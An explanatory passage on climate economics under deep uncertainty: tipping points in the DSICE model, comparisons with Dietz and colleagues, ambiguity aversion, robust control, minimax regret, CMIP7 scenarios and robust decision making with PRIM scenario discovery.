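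The price for 2005 is also uncertain, but for a different reason. It depends on assumptions about preferences and tipping, and ranges from $12 to $130 across those that Cai and colleagues test.

### Five tipping points at once

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, extend DSICE to five parts of the climate system: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, the Atlantic overturning circulation (which carries heat northwards) and El Niño (the periodic warming of the Pacific). Each becomes more likely to tip with every degree of warming above 1 °C. If warming stayed at 2 °C for a century, the assumed rates would give about a 44% chance that at least one would tip, before allowing for interactions between them.

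Adding tipping points to the model raises the social cost of carbon for 2010 from $15 to $116 a tonne. The planner cuts emissions by 56% immediately, compared with 18% in the model without tipping points, and ends them by 2050. Warming levels off at about 1.4 °C. The chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 falls from 46% on the original model's temperature path to 11%.

One tipping event can make another more likely, so the price does not always fall when something tips. If the Greenland ice sheet starts to disintegrate, fresh water flows into the North Atlantic and makes a collapse of the overturning circulation more likely. That collapse is the costliest event in the model, so the planner has more reason to prevent it and the price jumps. If the circulation collapses anyway, the price drops sharply. On average, these interactions matter much less than in a single bad sequence. Without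 them, the initial price would be $109 instead of $116.

The eightfold increase combines tipping points with a change of preferences. Cai and colleagues give enough results to separate the two:

| Preferences | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| As in DICE: γ = 1.45, ψ = 1/1.45 | $15 | $28 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 1/1.5 | $36 | $104 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 3.066 | $36 | $116 |

With DICE's own preferences, the five tipping points add $13, nearly doubling the price. Changing ψ raises the price to $36 before any risk is included. It also makes the tipping points add far more to the price, because much of their damage comes late. The final increase in risk aversion adds $12. The planner's patience therefore contributes more to the headline figure than risk aversion does.

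### Why another study finds only 25%

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, estimate a much smaller effect. They rebuilt the tipping-point components of earlier studies inside one model with separate damages for each country. Their eight tipping points raise the average social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from $52 to $65. When they vary all their assumptions together, the average increase is 43%, and in about a tenth of the runs the cost at least doubles.

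The eightfold rise and the rise of a quarter measure different changes. Dietz and colleagues keep the welfare function fixed and use a φ of 1.5, close to the 1.45 in DICE, so their result should be compared with the first row of the table above, where the price rises from $15 to $28. The price rises by about $13 in both studies, but the percentages differ because Dietz and colleagues start from $52 rather than $15.

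The match is partly a coincidence, because the studies disagree about where the harm comes from.

| Tipping point | Eventual loss of world output assumed by Cai and colleagues | Effect on the social cost of carbon in Dietz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15% | −1.4% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 10% | +1.8% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 5% | +2.9% |
| Amazon rainforest | 5% | +0.1% |
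| El Niño | 10% | No separate estimate |
| Thawing permafrost | Only through the ice sheets | +8.4% |
| Methane from the sea floor | Not included | +13.1% |

In Dietz and colleagues' model, a slower Atlantic circulation is slightly beneficial because it reduces warming in some countries, mainly in Europe. They count no other effects of the slowdown, such as changes in rainfall or fisheries. For the Amazon, they include the release of carbon from Cai and colleagues' model but not the 5% loss of output. Most of their increase comes from methane and permafrost, and the methane effect depends heavily on how much gas escapes, ranging from 4% to 49%.

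The lack of an optimising planner probably explains less of the gap. Dietz and colleagues run the model 10,000 times with emissions taken from fixed scenarios, so nobody in it can respond to a tipping event. But an extra tonne of emissions still makes the temperature-driven events more likely, and the calculation includes that harm. Their welfare function also accounts for some risk. When they raise φ to 2, the average effect of the tipping points grows from 24.5% to 58%, because a few very bad runs count for more.

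Neither set of losses is well established. Cai and colleagues call the final damages the most debatable part of their calibration. For a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, they use a loss of 15%, reduced from the 25–30% in older DICE studies, which had loosely compared the collapse to the Great Depression. Dietz and colleagues rely on components with a basis in physical science, but leave out what nobody had yet modelled. In the title of their reply to critics, they call their estimates "a probable lower bound". Their figure is better evidence about the channels economists have studied, while the eightfold increase found by Cai and colleagues shows what would follow if losses were large and the planner were patient.

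### A price that starts high and falls

In DICE and DSICE, the carbon price normally rises over time because damage grows with the economy. Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner got a different result in 2019 by treating carbon dioxide as a financial asset with a negative return. Their model also uses Epstein-Zin preferences, and its carbon price starts high and is expected to decline.

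Part of today's carbon price in that model is an insurance premium against the possibility of very large damages. As people learn how bad the damages are, there is less left to insure against. Abatement also becomes cheaper. In DSICE, the growth shocks never stop and the threat of tipping lasts until the event occurs, so the reason for insurance does not fade in the same way. Whether the price should rise or fall over time therefore depends partly on how quickly people learn.

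DSICE itself leaves out learning about climate sensitivity, for which it uses a single value. Economists since David Kelly and Charles Kolstad in 1999 have built models in which the planner does learn. The planner starts with a belief about the strength of the climate's feedbacks, observes the temperature each year, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. For a normally distributed belief the rule is

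1 / (new variance) = 1 / (old variance) + 1 / (variance of the error in the year's evidence)

In the earlier example, the feedback strength f has a standard deviation of 0.13. If one year's temperature alone gave an estimate of f with a standard error of 1, a value chosen purely for illustration, the standard deviation would still be 0.096 after fifty years of observations and 0.079 after a hundred. Natural variation in the weather makes each year's temperature weak evidence about f.

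The prospect of learning affects today's policy in two opposite ways. It gives a planner a reason to postpone costly abatement until better information arrives, but carbon dioxide stays in the air, so a planner who waits may learn too late. Cai reports that Harrison Hong and colleagues found that adaptation to climate disasters is worth more when people are learning how often disasters strike. Kelly and others found that the best amount of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, depends heavily on the planner's initial beliefs.

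### The cost of solving for a rule

A rule has to cover every combination of circumstances, and each variable added to the model multiplies the number of combinations. Economists call this the *curse of dimensionality*. DSICE has nine variables: capital, three stocks of carbon, two temperatures, two productivity variables and the state of the tipping point. A grid with ten values for each would have a billion points. The model with five tipping points needs sixteen variables, and its grid would have ten million billion points.

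The solution method, *value function iteration*, starts in the last year and works backwards. For each situation in a given year, the computer finds the consumption and abatement that maximise the sum of welfare now and expected welfare later. It then fits a smooth function through the results and moves back one year. Cai, Judd and Lontzek reduce the work by approximating this function with polynomials that have few terms. Limiting a polynomial in six variables to a total degree of four, rather than degree four in each variable, cuts the number of coefficients from 15,625 to 210. Even so, their largest case required 366 billion separate optimisations and ran on 110,688 processor cores for almost eight hours. To check the method, they switched off the randomness and found that the answer agreed with a standard solution of the deterministic model to at least three digits.

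Some newer methods avoid computing the whole rule. In 2023, Cai and Kenneth Judd published one that simulates possible futures directly and can handle hundreds of variables on a desktop computer. At each step, it solves a simpler problem in which the planner treats the rest of the future as certain. They used it to solve simplified versions of DSICE that left out Epstein-Zin preferences.

Neural networks are another way to avoid the grid. The network takes the state of the world as its input and returns the planner's decisions. Programmers train it on simulated states, adjusting it until the decisions satisfy the model's equations as closely as possible. Training can concentrate on states that the economy is likely to reach instead of covering a whole grid, but the network may then be least accurate in the rare disasters that matter most to the planner. Cai lists these deep-learning methods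 among the tools that should improve IAMs, and Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Kenneth Gillingham and Simon Scheidegger reviewed them in 2025.

### What a faster computer would not fix

A better solver does not change a model's economic assumptions. In Golosov and colleagues' model, all markets are competitive, and a correct carbon tax is enough to make the market outcome match the planner's, including the pace at which firms use up the world's oil. DSICE solves the planner's problem directly. In these models, a bad shock lowers output but does not cause unemployment or bank failures, so the models cannot represent a climate shock turning into a financial crisis.

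The planner can also cut emissions implausibly fast. The immediate 56% cut in the model with five tipping points would have meant closing power stations and replacing vehicles on a huge scale within a year. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek acknowledge that real emissions cannot adjust this quickly and their model has relatively low abatement costs.

Finally, the planner treats the tipping probabilities in each run as correct. The five tipping rates come from a survey in which climate scientists gave widely differing answers. For some interactions, they disagreed even about whether one event would make another more or less likely. Cai and colleagues use average answers and then test alternatives, but each run still represents the scientists' disagreement as a known risk. The precision of the resulting carbon price depends on this simplification.

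## How can a policy be chosen when the probabilities are unknown?

A planner who distrusts averages of conflicting expert answers, like those behind the five tipping rates, can use decision rules that need no agreed probability, or rules that treat disagreement between models as a drawback in itself.

Suppose a government can choose a weak, moderate or strong climate policy, and climate change may turn out mild or severe. The first two columns of this invented example give the total cost of each policy, including abatement and climate damage.

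| Policy | Cost in mild world | Cost in severe world | Average cost if severe has a 5% chance | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 20 | 12 |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Strong | 7 | 8 | 7.1 | 8 | 5 |

A planner who trusts the 5% probability and minimises the average cost chooses the weak policy. One who minimises the worst cost ignores the probability and chooses the strong policy. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy costs in a given world and what the best policy for that world would have cost. In the severe world the best policy costs 8, so the weak policy has a regret of 12. A planner who minimises the largest regret chooses the moderate policy, whose regret is never more than 2.

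### Doubt about which distribution is right

Looking only at the worst cost throws away everything scientists know about probabilities. *Maxmin expected utility* keeps some of it. The planner lists the probability distributions that seem credible, and judges each policy by whichever of them makes it look worst:

choose a to maximise the minimum over p of E_p[U(a)]

Here a is the policy, U its utility, and E_p the average under distribution p. Suppose one climate model puts the chance of the severe world at 5% and another puts it at 25%. Every policy costs more in the severe world, so the 25% model gives the higher expected cost for all three. Those costs are 6.5 for the weak policy, 5.5 for the moderate one and 7.25 for the strong one, so the planner chooses the moderate policy. Only the highest probability on the list affects the choice. The planner would choose the weak policy if that probability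 were below 17%, and the strong one if it were above 60%.

The *smooth ambiguity* rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes account of every model on the list:

V(a) = sum over m of w_m × f(EU_m(a))

EU_m is the expected utility of the policy according to model m, and w_m is the weight the planner gives that model. If f is a straight line, the planner takes the weighted average of the models' expected utilities. If f bends downwards, an improvement counts for more in a model that predicts a bad outcome. This is *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of policies whose expected result depends heavily on which model is right. As f becomes more sharply bent, the rule approaches maxmin.

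With equal weight on the 5% and 25% models, the weak policy has an expected cost of 4.7 and the moderate one 4.9. But the weak policy's expected cost varies more between the two models, from 2.9 to 6.5, compared with 4.3 to 5.5 for the moderate one. If f is minus the square of expected cost, the planner treats the weak policy as equivalent to an expected cost of 5.03 under both models, and the moderate policy as equivalent to 4.94. The planner therefore chooses the moderate policy, accepting an expected cost 0.2 higher to depend less on which model is right.

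Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) applied this rule to DICE in *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*. Their full draft, *Ambiguity and climate policy*, gives equal weight to 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity. It compares business as usual with two fixed abatement paths instead of searching for the best policy. One path is designed to keep carbon dioxide below 560 parts per million and the other below 420. The draft expresses the benefit as a permanent percentage increase in consumption.

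With DICE's own damage function, ambiguity aversion makes little difference. As its coefficient ξ rises from 0 to 50, the benefit of the 560 path increases from 0.63% to 0.76%, and that of the 420 path from 0.09% to 0.25%. Millner and colleagues use 10 as their representative value, so a realistic effect would be smaller. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, the 560 path is worth tens of percent of consumption even without ambiguity aversion, and ambiguity aversion can greatly increase that benefit.

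Part of the reason is visible in a formula for the discount rate, which adds two terms to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + φg − φ²(s² + s₀²)/2 − ξ|1 − φ²|s₀²/2

Here g is average growth, s is the uncertainty about growth within each model, and s₀ is the spread in average growth between models. With φ = 2 and ξ = 10, a spread of one percentage point lowers the discount rate by 0.17 points, but a spread of a tenth of a point lowers it by only 0.0017 points. Under DICE's mild damages, the 20 distributions lead to almost the same consumption, so a planner who dislikes ambiguity faces very little of it. Ambiguity about climate sensitivity matters mainly if high temperatures are ruinous, and the size of damages at those temperatures is disputed.

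Ambiguity aversion can also reduce abatement. An ambiguity-averse planner wants to narrow the gap between the models' predictions. Abatement narrows it when it helps most in the models with the worst outcomes, but widens it when the models disagree instead about the cost of abatement. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, a publisher's account of a study by Peixin Liu and others, reports that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damages increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about abatement costs reduces it.

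Worst-case rules have the same property. Suppose the opening table had a third world, in which clean technology disappoints and the three policies cost 3, 9 and 25. The worst cost of the strong policy is then 25, so a planner who minimises the worst cost switches to the moderate policy. Cai calls worst-case decisions "often too conservative", but what counts as conservative depends on which disasters the modeller includes.

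### Doubt about every model on the list

All the models may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, call this *misspecification* and treat it separately from ambiguity, which concerns how much weight to give each known model. One response is *robust control*, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics. The planner starts from a reference model and imagines an opponent who changes its probabilities to do as much harm as possible, but who pays a penalty for moving away from it:

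choose a to minimise the maximum over q of { E_q[cost of a] − θ × D(q, p) }

The reference probabilities are p, the opponent's are q, and θ sets the size of the penalty. D is the *relative entropy*, the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the possible worlds. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the reference probability of the severe world in the opening example is 5%. If the planner chooses the weak policy and θ is 10, the opponent raises that probability to 24%, which raises the expected cost from 2.9 to 6.3. Subtracting the penalty of 2.1 gives a robust cost of about 4.3. The next table shows the robust cost for several penalties.

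| θ | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust in the model) | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.1 | Weak |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 7.1 | Weak |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | Moderate |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 7.1 | Strong |

A modeller can obtain any of the three policies from the same reference model by varying θ. In a 2025 talk, Hansen describes the underlying choice as how much weight to give best guesses versus potentially bad outcomes. Economists can use data to limit the opponent to plausible errors. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), Anderson, Brock and Sanstad did this for models of growth and climate. But past data do little to rule out errors about warming of 5 °C, so the penalty remains largely a judgement for the outcomes that matter most.

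The 2020 study uses a simple climate model in which temperature rises in proportion to cumulative emissions. The planner is uncertain about both the size of that response and the harm warming does, and these uncertainties compound. If damages grow as the square of temperature, a response 20% stronger than expected increases the harm by 44%, and a damage coefficient that is also 20% higher brings the increase to 73%. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, the interaction raises the social cost of carbon significantly.

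A later model adds research into clean energy. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, let the planner doubt four parts of the reference model: how much emissions warm the planet, how much warming costs, when research will produce a clean replacement for fossil fuels, and how productive investment is. The opponent shifts the average of each random shock by

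h = −σV′/θ

where σ is the size of the shock and V′ is its effect on welfare. The planner therefore worries most about errors where shocks are large and welfare is sensitive to them. The opponent can also change the odds of sudden events, such as a technological breakthrough.

In the model by Barnett and colleagues, uncertainty about technology matters most. The planner spends heavily on research and cuts emissions at once, partly to give the research more time to succeed. Greater aversion to uncertainty increases research spending much more than it increases emissions cuts. These results go beyond the usual question of how high the carbon price should be. However, Barnett and colleagues call their model stylised, and in it the whole transition depends on a single breakthrough.

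### Regret across models and discount rates

Minimax regret needs neither a reference model nor a penalty. If C(a, s) is the cost of policy a in world s, the rule is

regret(a, s) = C(a, s) − minimum over b of C(b, s)

choose a to minimise the maximum over s of regret(a, s)

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied minimax regret to the disputes over climate models and discount rates together. They combined six climate models, in which a trillion tonnes of carbon causes between 1.6 °C and 2.4 °C of warming, with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. They worked out the best abatement path for each of the 42 combinations, then calculated how much each path would lose if any of the other combinations were correct. They also included a policy of no abatement.

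The table shows the results for paths based on the French IPSL climate model, using central assumptions about costs and damages. Regret is a percentage of the present value of future world output.

| Discount rate used to design the policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 7% | 5.1% |
| No abatement | 44% |

The path designed for 2% has the smallest maximum regret of all 43 policies. A 2% path also has the smallest maximum regret under the eight other combinations of abatement costs and damages that DeCanio and colleagues tried, though the climate model it is based on varies. The highest peak warming under the chosen paths ranges from 0.9 °C to 2.7 °C across the nine combinations and exceeds 2 °C in only two.

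DeCanio and colleagues present this as a way for people with different values to agree, because it limits how bad the policy can look to any of them. But the result depends heavily on the lowest discount rate they included. Every path designed for a rate of 3% or more has its worst regret when the right rate is 1%. If 1% is removed from the list, applying the rule to the regrets they publish for the central case selects a path designed for 3% and based on the British Hadley model. Including rates below 1% would presumably shift the choice in the other direction. The rule therefore replaces an argument about the right discount rate with an argument about which rates to include, which may be easier to settle but is still an ethical one.

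Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, cover more of the structural uncertainty. They built 100 IAMs by combining five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five damage functions. For each IAM, they found the policy path that would be best if that model were true, then tested that path in all 100 models. Parameters with known distributions stayed random within each model.

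The minimax-regret path ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates do so later. Peak warming on this path averages 2.2 °C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6 °C, whereas across all combinations of policy and model it averages 2.6 °C and reaches 5 °C. (These temperatures are averages over the random parameters, so individual runs can be hotter.)

The path is strict because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes, on average, four times as much regret as a shortfall of the same size, and the largest regret is fifteen times as great. The highest regrets come from a damage function in which warming permanently slows growth. Forecasting tests by Richard Newell and colleagues are evidence against such functions, but minimax regret gives every model on the list full influence, however doubtful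 it is. The function's results also depend on a cap that Rennels and colleagues had to impose, which limits a country's gain from warming to five times its baseline output. Without the cap, warming would eventually make countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer.

Rennels and colleagues also computed the policy that maximises average welfare when all 100 models are given equal probability. It ends emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path, and they attribute the difference to the change of decision rule. Another of their results makes this doubtful. When they minimised average regret instead of the largest regret, the chosen path again ended emissions in 2050. Average regret is the average welfare of the best policy for each model, which is fixed, minus the average welfare of the policy being assessed. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising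 average welfare with equal probabilities, so the same rule produced two policies that end emissions almost thirty years apart. This difference must come from the list of candidates or the numerical search, because Rennels and colleagues chose the average-regret path from 100 ready-made paths but optimised the equal-probability policy freely. Some of the gap between the minimax-regret path and the equal-probability policy may have the same cause.

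The list of options also matters for a more basic reason. Regret compares each policy with the best one available. We can add solar geoengineering to the opening example, with an assumed cost of 9 in the mild world, where its side effects outweigh its benefits, and 4 in the severe world. The best cost in the severe world then falls from 8 to 4.

| Policy | Regret in mild world | Regret in severe world | Largest regret |
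|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Moderate | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Strong | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Geoengineering | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The planner now prefers the strong policy to the moderate one, although neither has changed and nobody chooses geoengineering. Ranking policies by average cost or worst cost avoids this problem, because each policy's figure depends only on its own results. A government that uses minimax regret therefore has to justify which rejected options it included in the comparison, as well as which possible worlds it considered.

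### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a planner always has probabilities to work with, because a probability is a degree of belief, which the planner can find by considering which bets to accept. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected utility. If the 5% and 25% models are equally credible, the severe world has a 15% chance, and the weak policy is best. A planner who chooses the strong policy is acting as if the chance were above 60%, and should be willing to defend a probability that high.

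Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each need a chance below one half. People often keep to such choices after someone explains the inconsistency, whereas they tend to change their minds in other well-known paradoxes. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) cites an experiment by Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti in which participants at the 2015 Paris climate conference also showed this ambiguity aversion, on average.

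The case for a government treating ambiguity differently from risk is stronger if it rests on the quality of the evidence, because people's persistence in a preference does not show that a government should act on it. Savage thought his theory suited only "small worlds", in which a person can foresee every contingency. Millner and colleagues argue that his conditions need not define rationality when information is incomplete or contradictory. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, likewise hold that a fully rational decision maker can treat ambiguity differently from risk. The 15% in the example could come from long records or from two models that contradict each other, and a planner may reasonably want to be more careful in the second case.

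The alternatives also have problems. Under the smooth ambiguity rule, a planner who cannot assign probabilities to the worlds must still assign them to the models, as weights. Millner and colleagues admit that this leaves them "a little uneasy", because doubts about the weights would call for another layer of weights. One version of their rule is also inconsistent over time, so the planner may make a plan and later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

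A planner can always produce a probability, as Bayesians rightly argue, but it may carry little information. It is often more useful to ask how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. In the opening example, the moderate policy has a lower average cost than the weak one if the chance of the severe world is more than one in six. Two experts who put that chance at 20% and 50% would therefore recommend the same policy, while two who put it at 10% and 20% would not. With hundreds of models and many uncertain parameters, there is no single threshold, so analysts who practise *robust decision making* search large sets of simulations for the conditions under which a policy fails.

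## How do scenario methods explore futures without probabilities?

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might unfold. Its writers claim that it could happen but usually do not say how likely it is. Before computers could run a model thousands of times, planners wrote a few contrasting scenarios by hand, and climate research still relies heavily on sets like these.

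### Five stories and seven emissions paths

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five stories about the twenty-first century, each with projections of population and income. SSP1 describes sustainable development, SSP2 a continuation of past trends, SSP3 rivalry between nations, SSP4 growing inequality, and SSP5 rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Teams used process-based IAMs to turn the stories into emissions projections and combined the stories with limits on the extra heat that the planet retains in 2100. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fossil-fuelled story with 8.5 extra watts per square metre, the effect of slightly more than two doublings of carbon dioxide in DICE's formula. Several models had no solution that kept the extra heat to 1.9 watts per square metre in a world of strong inequality or heavy fossil fuel use.

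In 2026 climate scientists replaced the SSP-based set of scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which research groups around the world run the same scenarios through their own climate models. The set is small because full climate models need so much computing time. The IPCC will draw on the results in its next assessment.

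| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as the designers think plausible |
| High-to-Low | Emissions follow roughly the same path until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero by 2100 |
| Medium | Governments keep the policies of 2025 and add none |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policy begins around 2040, and carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero by 2100 |
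| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C, with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2070 |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as the designers think plausible, and returns to it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more, and large-scale carbon removal brings it back |

The most disputed of the old scenarios, SSP5-8.5, has no successor. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider its emissions implausible now that renewable energy is cheap, many governments have climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than in the scenario. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the new High scenario brings 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7 °C at the top of the old set, and has about half the cumulative emissions. The top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios. The designers also dropped scenarios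 with no climate policy. Even the Very Low scenario now exceeds 1.5 °C, peaking at about 1.8 °C, because emissions have not fallen in the 2020s as they did in the old scenarios.

Removing an emissions path from the scenarios does not rule out the temperatures projected for it. The 3.3 °C figure is a central estimate, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the modellers' consortium IAMC, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the High scenario. Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 even under the Medium scenario.

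Climate policy is only part of the reason the range is lower. The Medium scenario ends the century about 1.7 °C cooler than RCP8.5, the forerunner of SSP5-8.5, but RCP8.5 was at the high end of what modellers expected without climate policy. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the Medium scenario with the average of those no-policy projections, about 3.5 °C of warming, and credits policy and technology with a reduction of only about 0.7 °C.

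The new scenarios are also inconsistent. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the IAM teams to leave out all effects of climate change on the economy, farming and energy use, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. In the High scenario, the world therefore warms by 3.3 °C with no effect on economic growth. This hardly matters under DICE-2023's damage function, where the loss would be 3.8% of output. If the much larger estimates of Bilal and Känzig are right, the economy would probably be too small to produce the scenario's emissions.

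### How earlier scenarios fared

Even a large set of scenarios can cover too narrow a range of futures if its writers share an assumption, such as that energy demand will hold up. The Tyndall Centre's *Decarbonising the UK revisited* (2026) compared more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000–2009 with what happened next. Britain's energy use is now far below the level in almost all of them. The energy researchers at the centre's workshop recommended commissioning scenarios from a wider range of experts and treating energy demand as a core part of every set.

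A small set of scenarios also misses combinations of uncertainties. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) says that narrative scenarios are easy to explain to policymakers but explore little of the uncertainty and ignore how separate uncertainties compound. Eleven uncertain factors that can each be high or low make 2,048 possible futures, so nobody can tell from seven of them which combination would make a policy fail.

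### Testing a policy until it fails

Robust decision making (RDM) starts from the policy and uses a computer to find the futures that matter. It grew out of an argument about combat simulations at RAND, the American research organisation. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. The developers of RDM later concluded that a model too poor to predict a war might still help a commander decide which ships to bring. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, applies the same reasoning to climate policy and argues that seeking predictions can make decisions worse.

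An RDM study is a cycle that starts with analysts and officials identifying the available policies, the goals, the uncertain conditions and a model that connects them. The analysts then simulate every policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and search the results for the conditions under which each policy misses its goals. Officials use these results to compare the policies, and the analysts design new ones to fix the weaknesses. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the cycle continues until the officials settle on a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

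In RDM, the people involved decide what counts as performing "reasonably well". Many studies set a limit on regret and count the futures in which a policy stays within it. Suppose one policy is the best available in 600 of 1,000 futures but exceeds the limit in 300, while another is never the best but exceeds the limit in only 40. This rule selects the second policy, which minimax regret might reject because of a single very bad future.

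In an early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Their agent-based model had 30 uncertain inputs. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and market shares for the main energy technologies. Emissions in these futures still differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century, so matching the past did little to narrow the range.

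Robalino and Lempert simulated four policies in every future: a tax, a subsidy, both and neither. The tax alone worked best where climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. In most other futures the combination was better, and where the tax did better, the difference was small. They then charted which policy was better for every pair of probabilities, one for high climate damage and one for obstacles to the spread of technology. Readers could find their own estimates on the chart and see which policy was better. Finally, Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to search for futures that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

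### Searching the runs for a pattern

*Scenario discovery* reduces several hundred model runs in which a policy fails to a short description, such as "this policy fails when fuel is scarce and demand does not respond to price". This is more useful to a minister than a list of the runs. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines scenario discovery as using algorithms to identify future conditions that may lead to unacceptable results.

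The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Each run is a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertain input. PRIM begins with a box that holds all the points. It then removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain, and repeats this until the box is small. Two measures, which OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis* also uses, describe how good a box is:

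coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

A description has high coverage if it accounts for most of the failures, and high density if it includes few successes. EMA Workbench's software guide *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies the method to data that Benjamin Bryant and Lempert published in 2010. They simulated an American renewable energy policy 882 times, and it was unusually costly in 89 runs.

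| Conditions that define the box | Runs inside | Costly runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Four | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Six | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The policy is likely to be costly when three conditions hold together: plant material for fuel is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive and consumers hardly react to prices. Adding three more conditions excludes every run in which the policy succeeds, but also about half of the costly runs. Choosing between the two sets of conditions takes judgement, because the longer set is more exact but harder to use.

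PRIM can also find patterns that arise only by chance. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this overfitting among PRIM's drawbacks, along with a tendency to miss better boxes elsewhere. In the example, the guide drops the fourth condition because it fails a test of statistical significance. No second box in the remaining 787 runs is good enough to keep, which leaves 21 costly runs unexplained.

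Neither measure is a probability. A density of 72% means that 72% of the sampled runs in the box were costly. It would be the probability of a costly outcome only if Bryant and Lempert had sampled futures in proportion to their likelihood, and RDM analysts use the method because they cannot sample that way.

### Five million futures

Lamontagne, Reed, Marangoni and colleagues (2019) carried out one of the largest climate applications of scenario methods in *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*. They adapted an existing IAM and varied population, economic growth, technology and climate sensitivity, along with the pace of abatement. The study used 5.2 million scenarios, according to Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*. A future counted as tolerable if warming was no more than 2 °C in 2100 and the economic outcome was acceptable.

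Lamontagne and colleagues found that few scenarios led to a tolerable future. One route, according to Tufts Now's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019), was to make energy carbon-neutral by 2030, but it also depended on climate sensitivity being low. If sensitivity is high, the chance of a tolerable future may already have gone. The researchers also found that rapid abatement is expensive now and does little to limit near-term warming, while the warming that later generations face depends mostly on what earlier generations did.

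According to Future Hindsight, the world must reach net-zero emissions by 2030 to have at least a 50% chance of a tolerable future. This is far stricter than the CMIP7 Low scenario, which reaches net zero around 2070 and still has a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. The economic test explains part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the futures that Lamontagne and colleagues chose to sample and from differences between the climate models. Like density, the "50% chance" is only a share of the simulated futures.

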